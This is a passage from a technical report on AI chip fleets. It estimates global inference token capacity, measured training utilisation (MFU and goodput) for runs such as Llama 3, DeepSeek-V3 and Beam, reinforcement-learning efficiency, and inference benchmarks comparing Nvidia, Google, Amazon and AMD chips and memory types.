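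The Index has other limits. Its scores come from a model of inference and apply to the agentic workloads that Epoch AI chose. The gap between an H100 and a GB300 could be much smaller for a service with short prompts, and it would be closer to 2.5× for pre-training. A single score also does not show the trade-off between total output and speed for each user. In a test that Nexithon cites, a rack of Vera Rubin chips produced 61 times as many tokens with 1,536 simultaneous requests as with five, but each user received them at a fifth of the speed.

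### How many tokens the world could produce

Another way to add up a fleet is to calculate how many tokens it could generate. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 for the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumed they all served Kimi K2.6, produced 1,000 tokens per request and gave each user at least 35 tokens per second.

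The calculation applies the roofline model to both phases of inference. Suppose a rack of GB200s handles B requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input. Prefill takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request, and decode takes another 0.5. Reading the weights a thousand times takes 868 milliseconds in total, however many requests there are, and reading the caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per request. The chips can begin prefill for the next batch while decode waits for memory, so the two kinds of work overlap:

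**time per batch = the longer of 1.5B and (869 + 0.5B) milliseconds**

The two are equal at 869 requests. Each additional request raises the rack's output up to that point, after which output stays at about 670,000 tokens per second and extra requests only make each one slower. The full model, which also includes speculative decoding, gives slightly more than 600,000 tokens per second.

Real systems are slower. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, and got the best fit with 65% of peak arithmetic, 30% of peak bandwidth and a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduce the rack's output to about 400,000 tokens per second. The largest test runs used far fewer than 72 chips, so applying the corrections to whole racks is an extrapolation.

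For all the racks together, the estimate ranges from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on input length. For comparison, Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second. That figure probably includes input tokens, in which case only a small part of it is output.

| Input tokens per 1,000 of output | Estimated capacity, output tokens per second | Output in 5 billion total tokens | Capacity ÷ use |
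|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 36 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 31 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 13 |

On these figures, the Blackwell chips alone could serve all current traffic many times over. Yet Anthropic was already cutting its customers' quotas at peak hours, which suggests capacity was scarce in practice. Several things could explain the difference. Many of the chips were training models or not yet installed, and some providers' models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. The traffic figure is also an average, while providers need enough capacity for their busiest hours.

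Epoch AI nevertheless expects a shortage, mainly because demand is growing faster than supply. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has risen about 10× a year. In Epoch AI's model, capacity grows 3.4× a year, in line with arithmetic throughput. At those rates, a 30-fold surplus would last about three years. If capacity grew 4.6× a year, as Li found for agentic inference, the surplus would last more than four years.

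Heavy use by programmers could bring the shortage forward. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each used about 1 million output tokens a day, and some engineers at Apple may spend $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times the capacity for long inputs.

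That comparison probably overstates the shortage. The estimates of Meta's and Apple's use are based on 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output. At 128,000 input tokens per 1,000 of output, Meta's total would include only a fifth as much output. Epoch AI also treats every request as a new conversation, so the chips must process all 128,000 input tokens. Coding agents usually continue an earlier conversation and can reuse the stored cache, which saves much of that work. Epoch AI assumes such reuse for 80% of input tokens when calculating what Apple's $300 would buy.

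The figure of 500 million is therefore probably too low for agents that reuse their caches. The capacity estimate is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on the workload, since the same chips produce 40 times as many tokens with short inputs as with long ones.

### One unit or several

The case for keeping H100e is mostly practical. Nearly every chip has a published peak speed, so anyone can check the conversion and apply it to older chips. A score based on a workload has to change when the workload does, and earlier estimates then need recalculating. Epoch AI also argues that operations per second is the most useful single measure because performing operations is the basic purpose of an AI chip. It acknowledges that H100e is an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications.

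There is a strong practical case for using H100e to estimate pre-training compute, because arithmetic is the main limit and the training-compute formula already corrects for utilisation. Replacing H100e with an inference score would make the estimate worse, because the score would include advantages of the GB300 that make little difference to pre-training.

FLOP/s is an equally poor unit for counting chips used for inference. The H200 is substantially better than the H100 but has the same peak speed, and for the GB300 the error can reach a factor of ten. Counting in bandwidth would correct the error for the H200 but not for the GB300, which has only 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth. No standard correction like MFU could fix the FLOP/s count, because the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches in decode varies too much with batch size and conversation length.

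Reinforcement learning falls between these two uses. A fleet's capacity for it depends on how time is divided between generating attempts and adjusting the weights, so neither H100e nor the Index alone is enough to measure it.

The best way to avoid the problem is to keep a separate count of each type of chip and convert only when the use is known. A total of 10 million H100e could be 10 million H100s or 4 million GB300s. Both fleets could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic, but according to the Index, the GB300s could serve ten times as many agents as the H100s.

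## Measured efficiency of training runs

### Six operations per weight per token

Chowdhery and colleagues introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on Google's PaLM, and it has become the usual measure of how well a training run uses its chips. Engineers calculate it from the rate at which the run gets through its training text:

**MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

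The number of operations per token is about six times the number of weights the token uses. The forward pass takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, just as inference does. The backward pass repeats this work twice, once to find how the error depends on a layer's inputs and once to find how it depends on the weights, so it costs four. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reaches six in the same way, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, uses the same figure. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active weights count, meaning those that process a given token. The total for a run is therefore:

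**training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens**

The rule leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer. In an example from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), these comparisons make up 22% of the arithmetic for a model with about 7.5 billion weights that reads 8,192 tokens at a time. The share can be much smaller in large models trained on short documents.

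Many runs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, but only the first calculation counts towards MFU. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilisation" on a data centre's dashboard, which can stay high while a chip waits for data from memory, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out.

### Llama 3 405B

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a dense model with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 H100s. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each chip did 430 trillion useful operations per second with 8,192 chips, an MFU of 43% against the 16-bit peak. With 16,384 chips, each chip's speed fell to 400 trillion, or 41%, because Meta divided the same batch among twice as many chips. It fell further, to 380 trillion, or 38%, when Meta trained the model on sequences of 131,072 tokens.

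Each token needs 6 × 405 billion = 2.43 trillion operations. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 16,384 chips process about 2.7 million tokens per second, so a batch of 16 million tokens takes roughly six seconds.

All the chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole run. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Faulty GPUs and faulty GPU memory caused 220 of the unexpected ones. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the average interruption took less than 17 minutes away from training. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and software handled the rest.

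The MFU figures describe the run's speed while it was working. The share of elapsed time that contributes to the finished model has a separate name, goodput, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) combines the two:

**chip capacity used = training compute ÷ (MFU × goodput)**

For Llama 3, 41% × 90% gives about 37%. An analyst who knows only a run's start and end dates needs this lower figure.

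### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of denominator

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its pre-training at 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The utilisation follows from these numbers:

- **Operations:** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴
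- **Chip time:** 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds
- **Speed per chip:** 343 trillion operations per second

DeepSeek's training run achieved 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, but only 17% of its 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, so 17% is closer to the share of the available speed it achieved. The 35% is the right figure to compare with Llama 3's 41%, because both are measured against the 16-bit peak.

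*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports DeepSeek's own measurements of MFU, 43.7% or 38.9%, both against the 16-bit peak. The two differ in how they count attention, where half of all possible comparisons between tokens are unnecessary because a token can draw only on earlier tokens. The higher figure includes the unnecessary half and corresponds to 432 trillion operations per second. The lower one excludes it and corresponds to 385 trillion, a difference of 47 trillion. Subtracting the necessary half, also 47 trillion, leaves 338 trillion. This is close to the 343 trillion from the six-operations rule, which excludes all of these comparisons.

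A reader could thus find 17%, 35%, 39% or 44% for the same run, depending on the number format and the counting rule.

DeepSeek's total of 2.664 million GPU-hours may leave out time lost to failures. It exactly equals the reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have calculated it from a measured training speed.

### Blackwell

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is the fullest public account of a large Blackwell run. Beam is an open mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active weights. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, mainly with 16-bit arithmetic. MFU was 21% when the run was going smoothly and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Goodput was 77%.

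Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an overall utilisation of about 14%. As a check, the six-operations rule implies that Beam needed 3.34 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing that by the total chip time gives 287 trillion operations per second per chip, or 13% of the 2,250 trillion that Reflection uses as the peak.

Beam and DeepSeek-V3 needed almost the same number of operations, yet Beam took 3.2 million GPU-hours and DeepSeek-V3 took 2.7 million. The GB300 has about 2.3 times the H800's 16-bit speed, so a forecaster who assumed equal utilisation would have expected Beam to need fewer than half as many hours as DeepSeek-V3. Lost time explains part of the gap, since DeepSeek's total may exclude it. But even at its steady speed of about 470 trillion operations per second, a GB300 did only 1.4 times as much work per second as an H800. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers probably explains much of the rest. At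 steady speed, DeepSeek-V3 reached 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak, while Beam reached 21% of the GB300's 16-bit peak.

Nvidia's benchmarks show much higher throughput. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,233 trillion operations per second per GB300 for DeepSeek-V3's design, and 1,048 trillion per GB200. The GB300 figure is about three times what DeepSeek got from its H800s, and equals 49% of the chip's 16-bit peak or 25% of its 8-bit peak. Blackwell chips therefore don't always run at low utilisation. But these are results under good conditions, tuned by the chip's maker, and a training run lasting weeks will usually be slower.

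Comparisons between such figures are rough. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) measures training on B300s in servers of eight but does not rank its software against Nvidia's, because the chips, the connections between them, the models and the batches all differ. The peak used in the calculation also varies. Reflection divides by 2,250 trillion, while other engineers use 2,500 trillion for the similar GB200. Using the higher peak would lower Beam's 21% to 19%.

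Mixture-of-experts models make high utilisation harder to reach. Nvidia found that matrix multiplications took about 70% of running time for Llama 3 405B, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Each expert's multiplications are small, and the chips must send each token to the chip that holds the right expert. Without careful programming, that traffic can take up to 60% of training time.

Long texts lowered Beam's MFU further, to 13.7% in a later training stage with texts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% with texts of 512,000. Part of this drop occurs because Reflection leaves out the comparisons in attention when it calculates MFU, and these take more computation as texts grow longer.

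### TPU, Trainium and Ascend

Google has published goodput for its Gemini models, but apparently not MFU. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in more than one data centre, with a goodput of 93% (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). The smaller run for Gemini 1.0 reached 97%. These figures show that Google keeps its chips running, but they don't measure how close the chips come to their peak speed.

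There also seems to be no public MFU from a large training run on Amazon's Trainium. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) tests Trainium3 in detail, but on inference and individual chip operations. This is a serious gap, given the size of Amazon's fleet.

Huawei has been more open about its Ascend chips. It trained *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 of them at an MFU of 30.0%, up from 18.9% in an earlier configuration with about 4,000 chips. Throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, an increase of about 60% per chip.

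| Run or benchmark | Chips | MFU | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 41% | Over 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 39% (17% of 8-bit peak by the six-operations rule) | Not published |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | About 6,000 Ascends | 30% | Not published |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Several groups of 8,960 TPU v5ps | Not published | 93% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | 77% |
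| Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark (2026) | GB300s | 49% (25% of 8-bit peak) | Does not apply |

The table uses 16-bit peaks for the Nvidia chips unless otherwise noted. For all of these figures, 100% is not a realistic benchmark. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a run on 128 H100s that reached 56% of the official peak. It also cites 794.5 trillion operations per second as the most an H100 can achieve in practice, and the run reached 70% of that. Heat and power are one reason the practical maximum is below the official peak. When Nvidia engineers ran a large multiplication continuously on an H100, its clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, while the official peak assumes 1,830.

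### Time lost to failures

Beam's run needed 103 recoveries in about 20 days, or one every 4.7 hours. Restarting took a median of 9.7 minutes, but the chips then needed another 50 minutes to return to 95% of their normal speed. In 19 cases the run crashed again before the chips reached that speed. Reflection also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, which lowered the goodput.

Larger runs fail more often because they have more parts. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 2.7 hours between failures for Llama 3's run, or about 44,000 chip-hours per failure, compared with 29,000 for Beam. At these rates, a run on 100,000 chips would fail every 17 to 26 minutes. If each failure slowed the run for an hour, as Beam's did, the run would hardly ever reach full speed.

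Google avoids much of this by letting a run continue on fewer chips. When part of the system failed during the training of Gemini 2.5, the rest resumed within tens of seconds and ran at about 97% of normal throughput until the repair, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more each time. A run on tens of thousands of accelerators was available 98.48% of the time, according to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), so a large run does not have to lose as much time as Beam did.

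Keeping spare chips also reduces the compute available for a run. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for pre-training and kept the other eight for replacements and less urgent work. The 6,144 chips in the run therefore came from racks containing 6,912.

### Gains from software alone

Engineers can raise a run's output considerably without new chips. Replacing one normalisation routine shortened each of Beam's training steps by 10%. Fixes for the final fifth of the run raised goodput from 73% to 92%, so the same chips completed about a quarter more training per day. Huawei raised Pangu's MFU through several changes, including overlapping communication with calculation and spreading work more evenly among the experts. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that many of the same methods raised a smaller model's MFU by 35%.

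Gains are smaller over software that engineers have already tuned. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) compares a new system for mixture-of-experts training with two existing ones on 128 to 12,288 GPUs. The new system was 13% to 14% faster on average and reached a mean MFU of 32.9%.

New chips can run less efficiently at first because their software is less mature. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how, as the team prepared to train on B300s, early test versions of PyTorch, the standard programming library, did not fully support the chip. Later versions ran more slowly on both B200s and B300s, and the team had to search through successive releases for one that worked well. Beam's 21% may partly reflect how recently Reflection moved to Blackwell, and forecasters should not assume that utilisation stays constant across chip generations.

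### Ordinary jobs and unpublished runs

Developers choose which runs to describe and have little reason to publish poor results. Huawei and Nvidia also sell the chips whose performance they report. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the largest models, rarely publish anything about utilisation.

The best evidence on ordinary jobs comes from inside Nvidia. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) examined 608 training jobs that a research group ran on H100s in 2025. The average MFU was 25%. The nine largest jobs, on 5,888 chips each, averaged 13.6%. A separate review of several internal clusters found an MFU of about 20%, well below the 35% to 50% that the company considers healthy.

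These averages probably understate the efficiency of a flagship run, because research jobs include experiments that nobody has optimised. One robotics team had left a debugging option on, and turning it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold. A developer paying for tens of thousands of chips would be more likely to notice such a mistake. But the averages describe much of the computing that surrounds a flagship run, and they show that 40% utilisation cannot be assumed.

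Reported figures can also be wrong. One job at Nvidia appeared to be among the most efficient, with an MFU of 54%, but counters on the chips showed that the matrix units were active only about 26% of the time. The software had calculated MFU using too large a size for the model's experts, and the corrected figure was 18%. An outsider could have found this error only by repeating the calculation from the model's design.

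### Reinforcement learning

All the figures so far come from training on existing text, apart from Nvidia's mixed collection of jobs. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate answers, and memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of this decode step.

Generation takes most of the time in nearly every published measurement. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that it took 58% to 71% of each step for a model with 7 billion weights. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65% to 72% for two setups tested at Nvidia. The share rises with answer length. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% for a programming model and 91% for a math model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026)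 collects results from about 70% to over 90%, with lower shares where answers are short.

The six-operations rule shows what this does to utilisation. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. If the chips train on every token once and do nothing else:

**overall utilisation = 8/6 × share of time spent training × utilisation while training**

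Suppose utilisation is 35% during the training stage.

| Share of time spent generating | Utilisation while generating | Overall utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 14% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

The calculation omits prompt processing, and discarded answers would change the balance, but it gives the right order of magnitude. The result also fits the ranges Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning.

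Larger batches help generation more than training. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calculates that a batch 32 times larger makes the training stage take 32 times as long but a decoding step only 2.32 times as long. Decoding therefore produces almost 14 times as many tokens per second, as long as the KV caches fit in memory.

Uneven answer lengths undo part of this advantage. In one test in *EfficientRollout*, the chips finished 99% of the answers within 30 seconds, but the last one took 123 seconds. They spent three quarters of that time on the final 1% of answers, with a very small batch. If the training stage has to wait for the last answer, chips that finish early sit idle. *History Rhymes* reports a GPU that was idle for about 76% of the generation stage.

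Developers have two main ways to reduce the waste. The first, speculative decoding, made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times faster in Nvidia's tests, but it made whole steps only 1.35 to 1.41 times faster because the other stages took as long as before. The second is to run generation and training at the same time on separate chips. Reflection did this for Beam, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generating answers for every one that adjusted the weights, so 80% to 84% of the chips were doing inference.

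The scale of post-training has grown greatly. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the model's total training time in GPU-hours. Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as its pre-training took.

### How far arithmetic is still the limit

Training is usually called "compute-bound", which is still a good description of pre-training if it means only that faster memory would help little. Huawei simulated about 10,000 possible designs for Pangu and found that arithmetic usually limited training, while memory access limited inference.

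Faster arithmetic does not always speed up training. Pedersen and colleagues followed a pre-training run on 6,144 GB200s that normally used a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. During some periods of debugging, the engineers used only 16-bit numbers, which lowered the chips' peak speed. The run still did about as many operations per second, so something other than peak arithmetic speed must have been limiting it. Its MFU rose because the peak speed in the denominator had fallen. In a run like this, counting a chip as several H100s because of its 4-bit speed would greatly overstate its contribution.

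The statement is mostly wrong for reinforcement learning. If generation takes 70% of each step and its speed depends entirely on memory bandwidth, replacing H100s with H200s, which have 43% more bandwidth, would shorten each step by 21% without changing the fleet's size in H100e. For Beam, generation took more than half of the combined chip time of pre-training and the main reinforcement learning run, so memory bandwidth probably mattered for more of that time than peak FLOP/s did.

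## Measured inference and the kind of memory a chip carries

### H100 against H200

Comparing the H100 with the H200 is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on memory, because the H200 has 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory capacity but no more arithmetic throughput. When both chips serve the same model, the H200's measured advantage ranges from none to almost a factor of five.

Baseten's *Evaluating NVIDIA H200 Tensor Core GPUs for LLM inference* reports tests of eight-chip servers on Mistral Large. CloudRift's *Blackwell Dominates* makes a similar comparison with the open model GLM-4.6. Both companies sell computing services. SemiAnalysis compares the chips at matched speeds per user, for example in *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*.

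| Model and tester | Workload | H200's extra throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Baseten) | 128 tokens in, 2,048 out, batch of 64 | 0–11% |
| gpt-oss 120B (SemiAnalysis) | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 7–12% |
| GLM-4.6 (CloudRift) | 2,000 tokens of context | 34% |
| Mistral Large (Baseten) | 2,048 in, 2,048 out, batch of 4,096 | 36–47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (SemiAnalysis) | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 79–115% |
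| GLM-4.6 (CloudRift) | 16,000 tokens of context | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (SemiAnalysis) | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 140–391% |
| Mistral Large (Baseten) | 32,784 in, 2,048 out, batch of 64 | 240% |

The H200's gain in the first row is smaller than the roofline predicts. Sixty-four short conversations are too few to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy, so memory bandwidth should be the limit and the H200 should gain close to 43%. Fixed delays, such as communication between the eight chips, probably took up much of each step.

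Memory capacity explains most of the large gains. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion weights. At 8 bits each, they don't fit in the 640 gigabytes of an eight-chip H100 server, so the model has to run across several servers connected by a slow network. One H200 server, with 1,128 gigabytes, can hold the whole model. gpt-oss 120B takes up only about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the H200's extra memory is of little use for it.

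The result for long prompts is harder to explain. With 16-bit weights, an H100 server has room for about 31 of Baseten's 64 long conversations, while an H200 server can hold all of them. If both servers read the weights and caches at full bandwidth, the H200s would be about 1.8 times as fast in decode, and including prefill would lower that figure. Baseten measured the H200s as 3.4 times as fast. The H100s may have lost time by discarding caches and recomputing them, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this.

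### Speed per user and throughput per chip

Most comparisons of newer chips come from InferenceX, an open benchmark that SemiAnalysis reruns as software changes. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes tests on almost 1,000 GPUs. For each chip, engineers try many arrangements and record the tokens per second that each user receives and the total tokens per second per chip, which usually includes input tokens. The best arrangements form a curve along which increasing one measure reduces the other.

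Speed per user and throughput per chip vary widely along one curve. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, racks of GB200s handling four requests at once gave each user 286 tokens per second, but each chip produced only 61. With 16,130 requests, each user received 18 tokens per second and each chip produced 14,659. Users waited 16 times as long per token, while throughput per chip rose 240-fold and the cost per million tokens fell from $10.12 to $0.04.

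Companies sell inference at different points on this curve. Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 offered about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues attribute this to smaller batches on the same hardware. They also found that a typical DeepSeek-R1 provider served each user around 35 tokens per second.

The standard InferenceX tests use random text and disable cache reuse between requests. Agents depend on that reuse, so the newer AgentX test replays real coding sessions, including their tool calls. According to Quilici and colleagues, more than 95% of the input in these sessions is already in the cache. At 95%, a request with 128,000 tokens of context requires prefill for only 6,400 tokens. Prefill speed therefore matters less, while memory capacity matters more because the system must keep a large cache available between steps.

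Nvidia and AMD both provide hardware and engineers for InferenceX, so its results are closer to what a skilled team can achieve than to average use.

### Where a 55-fold gap comes from

In February 2026 Patel and colleagues reported that a GB200 in a rack of 72 had up to 55 times the throughput of an H100 when running DeepSeek-R1 at 75 tokens per second per user. The GB200's specified 8-bit arithmetic speed is only about 2.5 times the H100's, and its memory bandwidth about 2.4 times.

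Other SemiAnalysis tests of the same model, run at 8 bits and 71 to 76 tokens per second per user, can be used to split the gap into steps. The H200 figure comes from the comparison with the H100, the B200 figure from *DeepSeek R1 · Chip Comparison*, and the rack figure from the comparison of the B200 and GB200.

| Step | Throughput gain | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to H200 | 3.5× | 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory |
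| H200 to B200 | 2.9× | 2.3 times the arithmetic, 1.7 times the bandwidth, more memory |
| B200 to GB200 rack | 2.4× | Fast links among 72 chips instead of 8 |
| Remainder | About 2.3× | Probably 4-bit numbers, plus differences in software |

The first step is the largest, although it adds no arithmetic. The 2.3× in the last row is about what halving the number of bits should give. The split between steps is approximate, because the tests took place at different times with different software and because changing the order of the steps would change the size of each one.

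Fast links let more chips share one copy of the weights, so each chip reads less. But the chips must then send tokens to the right experts and collect the results, which takes about 120 exchanges for each token DeepSeek-R1 generates. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second within a GB200 rack, compared with 50 between the B200 servers in SemiAnalysis' test.

The benefit of these links depends heavily on how fast each user receives tokens. In the same test, which used 4-bit numbers and short prompts, a GB200 had 1.15 times the throughput of a B200 at 25 tokens per second per user, 1.35 times at 75 and 4.4 times at 125. At 275 the B200 was ahead, because so few tokens were in transit that even the slow network had spare capacity. Patel and colleagues had found a different pattern in February, with a nearly threefold advantage at 60 tokens per second and almost none at 130. The speed at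 which a rack helps most therefore varies with the software and workload.

The GB200's throughput advantage over the H100 also grows with the speed delivered to each user. At 8 bits, SemiAnalysis puts the advantage at 11× for 54 tokens per second per user, 26× for 77 and 32× for 100. Over that range the H100's throughput falls by almost three quarters, while the GB200's falls by a quarter. A benchmark can therefore show a very large ratio if it is run at a speed the older chip can barely reach.

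A factor of 55 is a poor conversion rate for a whole fleet, because a company that uses its H100s for small models or overnight batches would gain far less by replacing them. The 25-fold gap between an H100 and a GB300 in Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is within the measured range.

### Faster software on the same chips

Throughput can rise without new hardware. In April 2026 Nvidia reported that the throughput of GB300 racks on DeepSeek-R1 had risen from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens per second per chip in six months, a 2.77-fold gain. The figures come from MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks in which companies submit their own results under common rules. The cloud company Nebius, an Nvidia partner, submitted the newer result.

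That was the largest of the four gains, and it came from the test with limits on response time. Without those limits, throughput on the same model rose 1.68-fold. Throughput on Llama 3.1 405B rose 1.52-fold with the limits and 1.21-fold without them. Nvidia attributes the improvement on DeepSeek-R1 to faster and fewer kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) and to dividing attention work more evenly among the chips.

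As in training, new chips have the most to gain from better software. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled in less than two months at some speeds, while the older H200's throughput did not change over four months in one setup. Golden and colleagues tested 13 software versions for Groq's chips over six months and found no significant difference between them. A new chip's advantage over an old one may therefore widen during its first year.

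Speculative decoding can add a further gain. DeepSeek-R1 has built-in components for multi-token prediction, which means predicting several tokens ahead. In one InferenceX setup, using multi-token prediction cut the cost per million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057. The benefit is smaller in large batches because the chips have less spare computing capacity to check the predictions.

An estimate of inference capacity that holds each chip's score at its launch value will miss gains like these. But it would be just as mistaken to assume that scores will keep improving 2.77-fold every six months, since much of that improvement came from correcting early inefficiency.

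### The newest large chips

Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks were starting to reach customers in August 2026. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that they achieve up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300 racks. This is close to the difference in specifications, since each Rubin chip has 3.5 times the 8-bit speed and 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300.

In November, Nvidia (2026) reported a second, much larger gain for Rubin over GB300, with more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt on agentic work with the model Kimi K3, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. The Rubin system handled 1,024 requests on 32 chips, and the GB300 system handled 48 requests on 48 chips. Rubin's throughput per chip was 28 times higher. Each GB300 served only one request, so the comparison again uses a speed at which the older system is inefficient.

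CoreWeave announced a tenfold gain per megawatt over the GB200 at one speed in a test of DeepSeek-R1. SemiAnalysis analysed the launch claims and put the gain at 5.4 times.

Google's TPU v7 has almost the same rated arithmetic and bandwidth as the B200. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) finds that TPU v7 delivers up to 50% better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 when running Qwen3.5 with 8-bit numbers. Given the similar specifications, much of that advantage probably comes from price. The test left out 4-bit numbers, multi-token prediction and separate chips for prefill and decode, all of which help Nvidia's racks. Google now sells TPUs as well as renting them, and Anthropic has committed to more than a million, mainly for training.

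Amazon's Trainium3 joined AgentX in November. Chen and colleagues report that it beats every chip except Vera Rubin on performance per dollar across the whole range of speeds, although its time to first token still needs improvement. Performance per dollar is useful to a buyer, but estimating serving capacity from a count of Trainium3 chips also requires their cost.

AMD's chips carry more memory than the Nvidia chips they compete with. Artificial Analysis' *Independent Performance Analysis of Leading GPUs* (2025), which reports tests AMD paid for, compared eight MI300Xs, each with 192 gigabytes, to eight H200s. On DeepSeek-R1, the AMD server's output peaked at about 4,100 tokens per second with 750 requests, against 3,250 for the H200s with 475. The H200s were faster with only 16 requests. The later MI355X has the same bandwidth as a B200 and more memory. Patel and colleagues found it competitive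 at 8 bits but well behind when they combined 4-bit numbers with separate prefill and decode, a gap they blame on software. AMD's first rack-scale system should reach mass production in 2027.

### HBM, GDDR, LPDDR and SRAM

All the chips discussed so far use HBM. Other types of memory make different trade-offs between bandwidth, capacity and cost. The table uses Golden and colleagues' figures for Cerebras and the earlier Groq chip, and the makers' specifications for the rest. When a chip's memory is full, each token takes at least as long as reading all of that memory. The last column gives the number of chips needed to hold the 500 gigabytes of weights in Kimi K2.6.

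| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all | Number for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms | 7 |
| Rubin | HBM | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 13 ms | 2 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 54 ms | 6 |
| Grace, the processor beside the GPUs in a GB200 rack | LPDDR | 480 GB | 0.5 TB/s | About 1 second | 2 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms | 12 |
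| Groq, earlier chip | SRAM | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 0.003 ms | 2,174 |

HBM suits both training and inference, but it is in short supply and cost about $15 per gigabyte in 2025. Buyers can spend less by getting less capacity for the same bandwidth. *RPU* (2026) proposes a lower-capacity HBM of this kind for decode, which would reduce both cost and energy use. This memory would suit reasoning models with long answers better than agents that need room for large caches.

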